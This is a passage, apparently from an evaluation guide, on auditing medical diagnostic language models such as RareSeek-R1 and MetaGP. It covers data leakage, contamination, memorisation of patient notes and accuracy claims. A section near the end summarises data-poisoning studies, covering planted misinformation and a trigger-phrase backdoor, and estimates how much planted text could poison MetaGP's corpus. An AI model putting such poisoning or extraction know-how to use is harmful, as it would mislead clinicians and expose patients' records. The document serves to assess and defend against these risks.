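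China's device regulator set a different test in its 2021 principles for classifying medical AI software. Software that analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose is a device, and it belongs in the highest-risk class if it assists decisions with an algorithm that is not yet well established. Software that handles only other information, such as a patient's complaints or the written conclusions of test reports, is not a device. On that reading, MetaGP would be a device when it drafts a radiology report but might not be one when it proposes a diagnosis from a written history. A Chinese hospital could therefore use a text-only diagnostic model on its wards that no device regulator has reviewed, leaving the hospital to check it. Separate 2022 rules on online care bar AI from replacing doctors in diagnosis and treatment and from generating prescriptions automatically.

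## Checking the training and test data

Anyone assessing a diagnostic model should check its data before its scores. A high score may come from leakage, which is information in the test input that gives away the answer and would be absent in real use. For example, a note that begins "known Wilson disease, admitted for treatment" already states the diagnosis. A model can score well on such notes and still be no help with an undiagnosed child.

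An audit covers four things, in order: where the records came from, which patients the developers excluded, who set the reference diagnosis (the answer that counts as correct) and from what evidence, and whether any test case also appears in the training text. Yang and colleagues describe RareSeek-R1's data in enough detail to check all four.

### Where the records came from and who is missing

RareSeek-R1's patient records date from January 2016 to April 2024 and come mainly from Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center and a platform that pools records from 82 hospitals in Tianjin. These records are a reasonable match for a children's referral clinic in China but a poor one for any adult emergency department. An assessor of MetaGP needs a breakdown of its 8 million records by hospital, year, department and patient age, because most of them could be routine outpatient visits.

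Records also reflect what doctors chose to do. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, points out that a laboratory test may be missing because the clinician thought it unnecessary, and that some diagnoses appear only because billing required them. A model can therefore learn to associate having a ceruloplasmin result, whatever its value, with Wilson disease, since doctors who order the test already suspect the disease. Software that runs before a child's first appointment will not have this signal, because no doctor will have ordered the test yet.

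Besides removing uncertain diagnoses, Yang and colleagues excluded records with missing sections or too little information, and they required at least one finding typical of the disease, or objective evidence such as a genetic or pathology report. Their methods section does not state how many records each rule removed, and an assessor should ask. Every remaining patient has a diagnosis, and diagnosed cases are probably easier than undiagnosed ones. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 children and its doctors eventually diagnose 400 of them. If a model names the right disease first in 68% of those 400, but would do so in only 20% of the other 600, its accuracy across the clinic is (0.68 × 400 + 0.20 × 600) / 1,000, or 39%. Nobody can measure the 20% directly. The nearest substitute is to test the model on patients who were diagnosed after years without an answer, using only their notes from before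 the diagnosis.

### Who set the reference diagnosis

RareSeek-R1's reference diagnoses came from the corroborated discharge summaries described earlier. The reviewers' close agreement shows only that they read the files the same way. If the treating doctor was wrong, both reviewers would probably repeat the mistake.

When a label such as "Wilson disease" comes from the discharge summary, the doctor who wrote it also wrote much of the history the model reads and chose which findings to mention. The model is therefore partly predicting what that doctor thought. An assessor can detect this by relabelling one or two hundred cases using evidence outside the notes, such as genetic results or the judgement of a panel that sees only the raw test data. If the model agrees with the discharge summary much more often than with the independent labels, it has learned to reproduce the doctors' opinions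 as well as to recognise the disease.

Billing codes can miss patients with rare diseases. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a rare-disease benchmark built from American hospital notes, reports that over half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct equivalent in the ICD billing codes. Its developers had software search the notes for rare-disease names, and four medical students checked the results. This method finds patients whom the codes miss, but the notes it selects always name the disease, so a tester has to remove the name before a model reads them.

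The scoring rule can also leak information about the test answers. Abdullahi, Mercurio and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, tested a system that ranks diagnoses by searching medical abstracts. Before scoring, they deleted every suggestion that was not a correct answer for any patient in the test set, to make the comparison fair to classifiers that choose from a fixed list. But a correct diagnosis ranked fifth rises to second if three of the four above it are deleted, and a doctor using the system would see all five.

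### How the answer gets into the input

Most developers check for leakage by looking for the diagnosis by name. *VeriDx* (2026) describes a typical check, in which a language model decides whether the patient's presentation states the final diagnosis and the software deletes the offending phrase. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* that such checks miss most of the leakage.

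The study used emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from one US medical centre, and prepared several versions of each case. Four language models then chose the most likely of 50 diagnostic groups. The table gives their average accuracy on the same 1,053 patients.

| What the models read | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Triage record (sex, complaint, vital signs) and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
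| Short summary written from the hospital record by a language model, as in many benchmarks | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Gaps of similar size appeared in 1,091 other patients from the same database. Deleting disease names from every version lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points and left the gaps unchanged. Other clues remained, such as the word "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. Between 42% and 47% of the discharge histories also listed a procedure the patient had undergone.

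Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on leakage, because a doctor at the bedside could have learned some of the extra detail by asking, and MIMIC-IV has no notes written at that moment. That caution matters less for the triage warning described earlier. The first row is the relevant one there, because the warning runs within ten minutes of arrival on roughly that information. They also let six models order tests, and the benchmark summaries raised those models' scores by 7.2 points on average but barely changed their ranking. A leaky benchmark may therefore still help a hospital choose between two models, but it will overstate how well either performs.

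A related fault is including results that arrived after the decision. Suppose a man with chest pain reaches triage at 13:10, a doctor requests a CT scan at 14:20 and the report confirms a dissection at 15:05. A fair test of a warning issued at 13:20 uses only what staff had written by then. The cutoff applies to when a note was written, because a discharge history describes the patient's arrival but may be written days later. *RareLens* (2026), a set of models for rare-disease care, applies the same principle by dividing each case into four visits and withholding later findings from earlier decisions.

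This check needs accurate times, and data preparation often destroys them. In *Observed, Curated, Reused*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found that rounding timestamps to the week erased the order of 83.3% of the diagnosis pairs they examined in MIMIC-IV. An assessor who receives records with rounded dates can't tell which results came too late.

### RareSeek-R1's input experiments

Yang and colleagues tested RareSeek-R1 on 4,306 records from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, varying which parts of each record the model received. In one experiment they added the parts in the order a doctor would collect them. In another they removed one part at a time from the full record.

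| Part of the record | Top-1 accuracy after adding it | Top-1 accuracy of the full record without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| History of present illness | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| Family history | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| Physical examination | 54.3% | 57.9% |
| Specialists' assessments | 52.3% | 57.8% |
| Test results | 68.4% (full record) | 52.3% |

Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 19.2% when a list of phenotype terms replaced the record. These terms are standard names for physical findings, taken from a vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO).

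Yang and colleagues conclude, with good support, that free text contains useful context that the terms lose. The terms came from a lossy process, in which DeepSeek-R1 translated the Chinese notes into English and another program picked out the findings. HPO has no term for a response to treatment or for much of what a scan shows, and among the correct diagnoses, the median share of supporting evidence with no HPO term was 23.1%. RareSeek-R1 did far better when the researchers kept only the terms known to fit the patient's disease. For patients with two to four such terms, its first five suggestions included the right disease 72.1% of the time, compared with 81.9% with the full text. That test leaks the diagnosis, because choosing the terms that fit requires knowing it, but it suggests that poor extraction explains much of the fall to 19.2%.

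The other reading is that the free text already contains the diagnosis. The one-line chief complaint alone was slightly more useful than everything else in the record combined. That might be because it described telling symptoms, such as "white reflex in the left eye for two weeks", which points towards retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer. It might also be because some complaints named the disease, as in "retinoblastoma diagnosed elsewhere, for chemotherapy". Many children probably reach a large referral hospital already diagnosed, and using only each patient's first admission, as Yang and colleagues did, doesn't exclude them.

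The evidence without HPO terms also looks suspicious in places. Treatments and procedures made up 23.0% of it, genetic results 8.2% and pathology results 7.2%. Yang and colleagues give the drug sildenafil as an example of a helpful clue to pulmonary arterial hypertension, but doctors normally diagnose the disease before prescribing sildenafil for it.

The methods section for RareSeek-R1 describes no step that removes disease names, treatments or genetic results from the model's input. It mentions removing diagnostic labels only for a comparison with doctors on 110 records. Senior doctors ranked the right disease first in 57.6% of those records. They would surely have done better if the notes had named the disease, so at least these records seem free of the most obvious leakage. Without retrieval, RareSeek-R1 scored 47.3% on the same records, well below 68.4%, but the cases were neurological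 and metabolic, and metabolic diseases were already among its weaker categories.

The model's familiarity with the hospitals' usual cases probably contributes too. The 4,306 test patients had only 75 diseases between them, an average of about 57 patients per disease. On 147 other records covering 109 diseases from the Guangzhou hospital, RareSeek-R1's top-1 accuracy from the notes alone was 31.2%.

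Both readings are probably partly right, and treatments and genetic results seem a likelier source of leakage than disease names. The developers could largely settle the question by searching the chief complaints for disease names, synonyms, genes and specific drugs, excluding those records, and recomputing the 47.5%. If the figure hardly changed, the context reading would be much stronger, but if it halved, we could infer little about undiagnosed children from the 68.4%.

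### Test cases the model has already met

External validation means testing on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. RareSeek-R1 scored 71.9% on 283 such patients, higher than on patients from its own hospitals. This is only partly reassuring because the 283 patients had only 21 diseases, and their hospitals belong to the same Tianjin platform that supplied training records, so their files were standardised the same way. Patients from a hospital in another province would be a harder test.

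Many rare diseases are inherited, so two siblings may have the same variant and nearly identical family histories. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test set, the model has already trained on most of the test case, even though no patient appears in both. Developers should keep all members of a family in the same set.

Published cases are the larger worry because the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. RareSeek-R1 was trained on published case reports, and two of its test sets draw heavily on published patients. Yang and colleagues don't describe any check for this overlap. The same problem affects any model trained on the literature. The 5.4 million papers used to train MetaGP probably include many of the reports used to build public benchmarks.

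Test cases can also leak through the data a system retrieves. Ahmed and colleagues studied programs that rank diseases by comparing a patient's findings with each disease's HPO profile. Curators build many of these profiles from case reports, so a profile may contain the test patient's own findings. The researchers followed 991 published patients through successive HPO releases and scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 for each case where the right disease comes first, 1/2 where it comes second, 1/3 where it comes third, and so on. The score was 0.26 in the last release before curators cited a patient's report and 0.84 in the first release that cited it. When the researchers deleted everything in the later release that cited the report, the score fell to 0.05.

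The deletion also removed facts that other papers supported, so 0.05 probably underestimates performance on new patients. But a control ruled out general growth of the database as the cause, because unrelated papers from the same period changed scores by only 0.002. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes another rare-disease system, reports that for 199 of the 370 patients in the LIRICAL collection, the disease annotations cite the paper that described that patient. LIRICAL makes up almost a third of RareBench, one of the public test sets for RareSeek-R1.

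RareSeek-R1's knowledge graph includes HPO's annotations, and its results fit this pattern. On Phenopacket-Store, the repository from which Ahmed and colleagues took their patients, retrieval raised RareSeek-R1's accuracy from 21.0% to 41.4% when the model had only phenotype terms. On the 147 unpublished hospital records, retrieval added only 2 points when the model had only notes. This difference could also arise because Phenopacket-Store's cases are already in HPO terms and match the graph directly, while hospital notes need conversion. Repeating the test with each patient's own paper removed from the graph would show which explanation matters more.

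In daily use, a doctor wants the software to find published cases that resemble the patient. But an undiagnosed child will have no report of their own in the graph, so a score that depends on finding the test patient's own report does not show how well the software will diagnose new patients.

### Tests an assessor can run

Most of these tests need only the model and some of the hospital's own records. The search for near-duplicates needs the developer's help.

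1. Split by date. For RareSeek-R1, use patients admitted after April 2024 and case reports published after October 2024, when its collection of reports ended. Its graph contains a February 2025 database of genetic variants, so tests with retrieval need later cases still. *DiagnosisArena* (2025), a benchmark built from journal cases, compares accuracy across publication years. One model, Baichuan-M1, did slightly worse on 2024 cases, which may mean that it had seen the older ones in training.
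2. Split by hospital. Test at a site that shares neither records nor a data platform with the training hospitals, and compare the same diseases at both. Otherwise an easier mix of diseases can hide a real drop.
3. Delete fields. Remove treatments, procedures, genetic results and pathology first, then everything written after the moment of intended use. Also run the model on age and sex alone, which shows how much it gains from knowing which diseases are common in the test set.
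4. Search for near-duplicates. The developer can compare every test case with the training text and count shared runs of, say, eight words. Standard phrases such as a normal chest examination will produce false matches unless the search ignores them. A person should read the closest pairs.
5. Blank out disease names, along with synonyms, abbreviations and gene names. *MMRareBench* (2026), a benchmark of rare-disease cases with images, replaces the diagnosis and its Orphanet aliases with a fixed marker, then runs automatic checks that reject about 30% of candidate items. But Zhu and colleagues found that a marker is itself a clue. It raised the accuracy of a simple word-counting classifier from 49.1% to 52.5%, while plain deletion did not help it. Deletion is safer.

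The word-counting classifier is also useful for checking a test set. If it does well, much of the answer can be found in the vocabulary alone. In Zhu and colleagues' study, it identified the correct diagnostic group for 55.1% of discharge histories, more than any of the language models did, though it had the advantage of training on similar patients.

### Patient details that the model has memorised

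A model trained on patient records may also reproduce them. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients, with the names left in. They then gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and compared that note with the patient's real ones.

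When the model was given only public details about a patient, such as age, sex and occupation, 4.8% of the text it generated matched the patient's notes word for word in runs of at least 30 tokens. When it was given the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and clinic, which an appointment reminder might show, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one such run. The model's output also revealed diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with a diagnosis scores higher than a random patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For matched patients whose notes were not in the training data, the average AUROC across six sensitive diagnoses was 0.22 lower, so the model was not relying only on age and sex.

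Word-for-word matching also exaggerates the harm, because 36% of the matching tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The experiment was close to a worst case, because it used identifiable notes, three passes through the data, only patients with a sensitive diagnosis, and a model that had not been further trained as a chat assistant.

RareSeek-R1's developers removed identifying details and used one admission per patient, which should reduce memorisation. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the revealing, patient-specific passages occurred in several of the patient's notes, so copying text from one visit to the next probably made them easier to memorise. Removing a name protects a child with a very rare disease much less than it protects a child with asthma, because the disease, age and city may identify the family. Before releasing a model, developers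 should test whether it reveals memorised details about their own training patients. This matters most for models like MedFound, which anyone can download and query as often as they like.

Memorisation is also a concern for models that forecast coded events. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) published tests for a model trained on structured records, along with an open-source toolkit. A correct forecast is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that predicts metformin after a diabetes code may have memorised the patient's record or learned how doctors treat diabetes. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) therefore adds clinically independent controls to distinguish the two, and warns that an average can hide leakage concentrated in a few patients.

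### Poisoned training text

Poisoning means planting false or malicious text in the training data. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. Their poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so the scores would not have revealed the attack. Checking the models' answers against a graph of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

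*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The result doesn't transfer directly to diagnosis, because a subtly wrong diagnosis is harder to notice than gibberish.

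Of MetaGP's 71.4 billion medical tokens, 0.001% is about 714,000, or the length of 80 average papers in its corpus. An attacker could publish that much text in journals with weak review. Ordinary errors enter the corpus the same way, for instance through retracted papers. An assessor should ask the developers for a dated list of sources, and ask whether they removed retracted papers and who could add text to the corpus. The hospital can also test the model for the few mistakes that would be most dangerous in its intended use, for example by asking whether a normal chest X-ray rules out aortic dissection (it does not).

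### What reporting checklists require

Three checklists cover much of this audit. Journals and reviewers use them to judge whether a paper discloses enough.

TRIPOD-LLM covers language models in medicine and, according to Zheng, requires developers to specify the population on which they built the model. It also has items on data handling, prompting, code sharing, fairness and the setting in which staff will use the model. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a systematic review, applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they frequently gave incomplete information on data handling and dataset characteristics.

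STARD-AI extends the older STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without AI-specific guidance. The original checklist already covers the eligibility criteria, the reference standard, the time between the test and the reference standard, and whether those running the test knew the reference result. The last two items are relevant to late results and to diagnoses left in the notes.

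The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* (MI-CLAIM-GEN) is the most specific about data. Under this checklist, studies should report the origin and original format of all data, and how developers made the labels, including the annotators' experience and agreement. Training, validation and test sets must be independent and split by patient, and the validation set includes any cases used to refine the prompts. Studies should also include a clinical model card that summarizes intended use, limitations and risks. RareSeek-R1's published account has mixed results on the checklist's main data items.

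| Item | What Yang and colleagues disclose |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Named hospitals and databases, with dates |
| How they made the labels | Discharge summary plus clinical corroboration, with a 5% manual check |
| Independence of the test set | Test records kept out of training, but no check against published case reports |
| Patients representative of real clinics | Confirmed rare diseases only |
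| Access to data | Subsets of the records for academic research on request |

The independence item is especially hard to apply to a language model. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of work in radiology, notes that older AI guidelines do not address models already trained on vast amounts of public text. RareSeek-R1's developers can account for the texts they used for training, but not for everything that went into the base model. A hospital's own recent, unpublished records are the safest test set, because no developer can have trained on them.

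## Judging accuracy on rare diseases

On rare-disease cases, MetaGP's average diagnostic score was 1.57, against 0.93 for GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model. According to Fahad and colleagues, physicians graded MetaGP's answers by hand, so 1.57 is presumably an average grade, and its meaning depends on the highest grade available. On a scale that ran to 5, it would be a poor score. Suppose instead that graders gave 0 for a wrong diagnosis, 1 for a partly right one and 2 for a right one. An average of 1.57 could then come from 57 right and 43 partly right answers in every 100, or from 78 right, 1 partly right and 21 wrong. In the second case, the model would be completely wrong for about one patient in five.

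A model's score also depends on who grades its answers. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, reviewed 36 earlier studies of language models and diagnosis, and in 34 of them people decided whether an answer matched the correct diagnosis. They cite one study in which two scorers agreed on only 66% of 80 published cases. Some answers are hard to grade. One patient had a heart attack linked to pregnancy, probably from a torn coronary artery, and GPT-4's list included peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth. A generous grader might give partial credit because both are heart complications of pregnancy, but the diagnosis is wrong.

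Before relying on MetaGP's score, an assessor should check the full paper for the grading scale, the number of cases and diseases, how often the graders agreed, and whether they knew which model had written each answer. The baseline, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, two years before MetaGP, so a lead over it is little help to a hospital choosing a model now.

*A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* makes the broader claim that MedFound outperformed other language models and specialised models on common diseases, external data and rare diseases, across eight specialties. The paper describes its rare-disease test as "long-tailed", meaning that it covers diseases with few records in the dataset. A disease can have few records because it is rare in the population or because the contributing hospitals seldom treat it. An assessor should read the list of diseases before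 assuming that the result covers conditions like Wilson disease.

Reese and colleagues got a very different result when they tested the downloadable version of MedFound, which ranked the right disease first in 0.1% of 5,213 cases. This is weak evidence against the version in the developers' paper, because the download lacked the fine-tuning for diagnosis, and a model without it may continue the case description instead of answering. Reese and colleagues could not test the fine-tuned version because it was not available, and a hospital without access to it could not check its accuracy either.

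### RareSeek-R1 by hospital and by disease

Yang and colleagues measured RareSeek-R1 by top-1 accuracy, which is easier to interpret than an average grade. On records from the hospitals that supplied its training data, RareSeek-R1 scored 68.4%, while the best general model, OpenAI's o1, scored 48.7%. On the 283 records from other hospitals, RareSeek-R1 scored 71.9% and GPT-5 scored 57.8%, a difference of about 40 patients.

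With 283 patients, chance could move a score by about 5 percentage points either way, so it is unlikely to explain RareSeek-R1's lead over GPT-5. The bigger limitation is that the test covered only 21 of more than 10,000 rare diseases. Strong results on two or three of those 21 could account for much of the model's score.

Accuracy also varied a lot between types of disease. On the internal records it was above 80% for tumours, rheumatological diseases and urogenital diseases, but 49.8% for metabolic diseases, 47.7% for infertility disorders and 28.6% for immune diseases. A clinic can use these figures to adjust the headline number to its own patients. If half of its referrals are metabolic, a quarter immune and a quarter tumours, a rough estimate is

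0.50 × 49.8% + 0.25 × 28.6% + 0.25 × 80% ≈ 52%.

This is well below 68.4%, and the model hasn't changed. Wilson disease is a metabolic disorder, so a liver clinic should pay more attention to the metabolic figure than to the average.

Averaging over patients can also hide failures on the rarest conditions. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of the 90 patients with one disease in a test set, but only 10% of the 10 patients with another. Its accuracy over all patients is 73%, but the average of its accuracies on the two diseases is 45%. A model for rare diseases should be reported with both numbers, since its purpose is to help with conditions that a doctor may see once in a career.

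On the 110 neurological and metabolic records that nine doctors also diagnosed, RareSeek-R1's accuracy was 47.3%, close to the mid-level doctors' 47.9% and well above the junior doctors' 37.6%. Retrieval raised it to 58.2%, about the same as the senior doctors. The comparison probably favors the model, because the doctors worked without the reference books and other tools a specialist would use for a suspected rare disease. The same doctors later rediagnosed the cases with the model's help.

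### What genetic results add

For 147 patients, Yang and colleagues had both the notes and a shortlist of suspicious genetic variants. A laboratory had sequenced each patient and both parents, which makes it easier to rule out harmless variants. The table gives RareSeek-R1's top-1 accuracy with and without retrieval from its knowledge graph.

| What the model received | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
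|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| Variants only | 47.7% | 55.7% |
| Notes and variants | 57.5% | 77.0% |

The variants alone were more useful than the notes alone because a shortlisted variant can nearly identify the disease. Wilson disease, for example, results from faults in the ATP7B gene, so a laboratory that shortlists a damaging ATP7B variant has already done much of the diagnostic work. The notes still matter because they help to choose between several suspicious variants, and the graph links each variant to its disease.

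The 77.0% accuracy therefore applies to patients who have been sequenced and whose laboratory has issued a shortlist. If one child in four arrives at a clinic with such a shortlist and the rest have only notes, the expected accuracy is 0.25 × 77.0% + 0.75 × 33.2%, or about 44%. The 77.0% comes from only 147 patients, so its margin of error is about 7 points either way.

### Exomiser and the dispute over comparators

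Other software besides language models can propose rare diseases. One example is Exomiser, which many diagnostic laboratories and the UK's Genomic Medicine Service use. A person or another program first converts the patient's file into coded findings called HPO terms. Exomiser compares these with the findings that databases list for each disease and ranks the diseases by how well they match. It can also use sequencing data to rank the patient's genes.

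Programs of this family usually give more weight to findings that few diseases share. Base_IC, the simplest one that Yang and colleagues tested, adds up the information content (IC) of every finding that the patient and the disease have in common. A usual definition is

IC = −log₂(share of diseases that have the finding).

Suppose a catalogue lists 10,000 diseases, of which 1,000 cause vomiting and 5 cause Kayser-Fleischer rings, the copper deposits at the edge of the cornea that are typical of Wilson disease. Vomiting adds 3.3 points to a disease's score and the rings add 11.0. If a child has both, Wilson disease scores 14.3 points and ranks near the top. If the eye doctor wrote "brownish band at the corneal margin" and the software that codes the notes missed it, Wilson disease drops to 3.3 points and ties with 999 other diseases.

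Published comparisons between Exomiser and language models differ mainly in how the findings were coded. Yang and colleagues automatically coded the hospital records. The two public collections, RareBench and Phenopacket-Store, contain terms that curators had already prepared.

| Test cases | Coding of findings | Exomiser, top-1 | Language models, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,306 internal hospital records (Yang and colleagues) | Automatic | 5.7% | RareSeek-R1: 19.2% from the coded terms, 68.4% from full notes |
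| 283 external hospital records (Yang and colleagues) | Automatic | 4.6% | From full notes, RareSeek-R1: 71.9%; GPT-5: 57.8% |
| 1,197 RareBench cases (Yang and colleagues) | Curated | 23.2% | RareSeek-R1: 39.2%; GPT-5: 35.3% |
| 5,213 Phenopacket-Store cases (Yang and colleagues) | Curated | 27.0% | RareSeek-R1: 21.0%, or 41.4% with retrieval |
| 5,213 Phenopacket-Store cases (Reese and colleagues) | Curated | 35.5% | o1-preview: 23.6% |

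Results on curated terms are mixed. Exomiser beat the plain language models on Phenopacket-Store but did worse than they did on RareBench, although its accuracy there over the first ten suggestions nearly matched RareSeek-R1's (57.5% against 57.7%). Reese and colleagues found that Exomiser's lead over o1-preview grew as more suggestions were counted. Exomiser had the right disease in its first ten for 58.5% of cases, against 36.8% for o1-preview.

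Exomiser's scores in the last two rows are 8.5 points apart, even though both come from the same repository. Reese and colleagues accepted the name of a disease group, such as geleophysic dysplasia for geleophysic dysplasia 2, because no tool had genetic information to tell the subtypes apart. Yang and colleagues' main count requires the exact code. This difference in scoring rules probably explains some of the gap, and software versions may explain the rest. RareSeek-R1's 21.0% and o1-preview's 23.6% therefore don't show that o1-preview is better.

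Both groups also have a stake in the outcome. Yang and colleagues built RareSeek-R1, and several of Reese's co-authors belong to the Monarch Initiative, the consortium that developed Exomiser. Each group gave its own tool the kind of input the tool was designed for, though I would not read bad faith into either study.

Exomiser's results on published cases may be too high for another reason. Phenopacket-Store takes its patients from papers, and Ahmed and colleagues measured how much a ranking program's score rises once curators have used the patient's own paper. Language models may have trained on the same papers, so both kinds of software may have an unfair advantage on this test, and it is unclear which has the larger one.

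On hospital records, by contrast, Exomiser lacked the input it would get in a good laboratory, where a geneticist chooses the terms and loads the sequencing data. Adding variants for the 147 sequenced patients raised its top-1 accuracy from 12.9% to 40.8%. Reese and colleagues also cite the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, in which Exomiser ranked the correct gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 patients with a molecular diagnosis. Those were different patients, and finding the gene is not quite the same as naming the disease, but a hospital that already runs Exomiser should still compare a new model with Exomiser as its own laboratory uses it. The 5.7% is a fair estimate of Exomiser's accuracy only for a hospital that would give it automatically coded notes.

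### Why the input decides the result

Yang and colleagues tested how much of Exomiser's weak performance came from the coding. For each internal record, they kept only the terms that HPO lists for the patient's confirmed disease and ran Exomiser again. The table gives the share of patients whose disease was among Exomiser's first five suggestions.

| Terms that fit the disease | Patients | All extracted terms | Fitting terms only |
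|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2,368 | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,675 | 13.4% | 36.9% |
| More than 4 | 263 | 13.4% | 42.7% |

Removing the irrelevant terms nearly tripled Exomiser's accuracy for patients with at least two relevant terms, but made no difference for the 55% of patients with at most one. Accuracy across all 4,306 patients rose only from about 14% to about 24%. This method can't be used for diagnosis because it requires already knowing the diagnosis. It does show that automatic coding causes two separate problems for Exomiser, too many misleading terms and too few useful ones, and that better filtering would fix only the first.

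Given the same cleaned terms, RareSeek-R1 did better than Exomiser, scoring roughly 55% over all patients. Part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than reading the full notes. One likely source is its training on records from the same hospitals, which gives it information that Exomiser lacks about which diseases are common there.

General language models are just as sensitive to the input. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of the 121 diseases in the first edition of China's rare-disease catalogue. The right disease was among its six suggestions for 90.1% of them, and its main suggestion was right for 94 of the 121, or 78%. The descriptions included the typical findings and left out irrelevant ones, but real patients rarely present that way.

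At the other extreme are patients whom specialists have failed to diagnose. VUMC, the medical centre of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, reports a test on intake summaries from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for such patients. ChatGPT's list included the final diagnosis in 13.3% of cases and the list from Llama, Meta's open model, in 10.0%, compared with 5.6% for past clinical review. Both models did better than the clinicians, which is encouraging, but each still missed the diagnosis for more than 85% of patients. The specialist clinic in the intended-use statement sees referred children without a diagnosis, so a figure between 13.3% and RareSeek-R1's 31.2% on notes alone seems a more sensible starting guess than 68.4%.

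A test can resemble clinical use more closely without waiting for such hard cases. *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* used only records from before each patient's first confirmed diagnosis, and removed genetic results, biopsies and other findings that would make the answer obvious. This left the history, the examination, routine blood tests and similar information that a general hospital would have.

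Accuracy can also depend on the type of note. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a single-centre study, used only admission records. Outpatient notes in large Chinese hospitals are typically brief, because a doctor may see nearly 100 patients in a day. A model that does well on detailed admission records could do badly on these notes, and many people with an undiagnosed rare disease are first seen in outpatient clinics. According to the same study, keeping hospital records private, the usual defence against leakage, may not be enough because patients may have posted their own files online.

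### Newer systems and simple baselines

Some newer systems combine a language model with programs like Exomiser. DeepRare, one of the best known, coordinates more than 40 specialised tools and knowledge sources. It accepts free text, HPO terms and genetic results, and links each step of its reasoning to medical evidence that a doctor can look up. Its developers tested it on nine datasets from Asia, North America and Europe, covering 14 specialties. Yang and colleagues describe the gains from such hybrids as modest and say that the hybrids still depend on accurate extraction of findings. They are describing a competitor, but the objection is reasonable, because if the first step misses a finding such as the Kayser-Fleischer ring, the other tools will search for the wrong thing.

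Evaluations of complicated systems should also include a simple baseline. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* describes a pipeline with several stages of searching, reranking and explanation, tested on 10,895 cases of 1,727 diseases. The full pipeline put the right disease in its first ten suggestions for 55.1% of cases. A classifier that only weighs the words in the case description did so for 62.8%. A version of the pipeline that cited similar published cases gave better-supported explanations but ranked the diseases less accurately.

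The classifier can suggest only diseases that appear in its training examples, while a language model can sometimes suggest others. But a developer who does not compare the system with the classifier has not shown that the system's expensive parts help.

### Record-trained models against current general ones

Whether training on records is worthwhile depends on the alternative, which for most hospitals is a general model they can already use. The best evidence for it is RareSeek-R1's 14-point lead over GPT-5 on the external hospital records. The other models that Yang and colleagues trained the same way also improved, so the benefit is not limited to one base model.

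RareSeek-R1's lead, however, shrinks as the cases become less like its training records. It led the best general model by about 20 points on records from the training hospitals, 14 on records from other hospitals on the same data platform, and 4 on RareBench, where its uncertainty range overlaps with GPT-5's. Its knowledge of local habits and diseases is useful to those hospitals but much less useful to a hospital in another country.

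The comparison is also not quite even, because RareSeek-R1 had trained on thousands of patients from these hospitals, while GPT-5 got a note and had to choose among all known diseases. A fairer test would give GPT-5 the clinic's list of common diagnoses, a few solved cases, and access to the same knowledge graph.

Reese and colleagues found that every general model they tested outperformed the specialised medical models. The best specialised model, Meditron3-70B, ranked the right disease first in 19% of cases. The test used lists of coded findings, so models trained on clinical prose had little chance to use that training, and the result doesn't rule out an advantage on real notes. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* also found that general models outperformed dedicated clinical tools.

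Record-trained models can also fall behind as general models improve. Newer general models have overtaken both GPT-4, the baseline for MetaGP, and GPT-5, the baseline for RareSeek-R1. MetaGP's developers started from Qwen-1.5, and someone would have to repeat the training on a newer model to benefit from its improvements. Fahad and colleagues list MetaGP's size as a limitation, because a smaller model may retain less general medical knowledge. These points don't prove that a current general model would beat MetaGP on rare diseases, but a published lead over GPT-4 can't rule it out. The burden of proof should fall on those who favour the specialised model.

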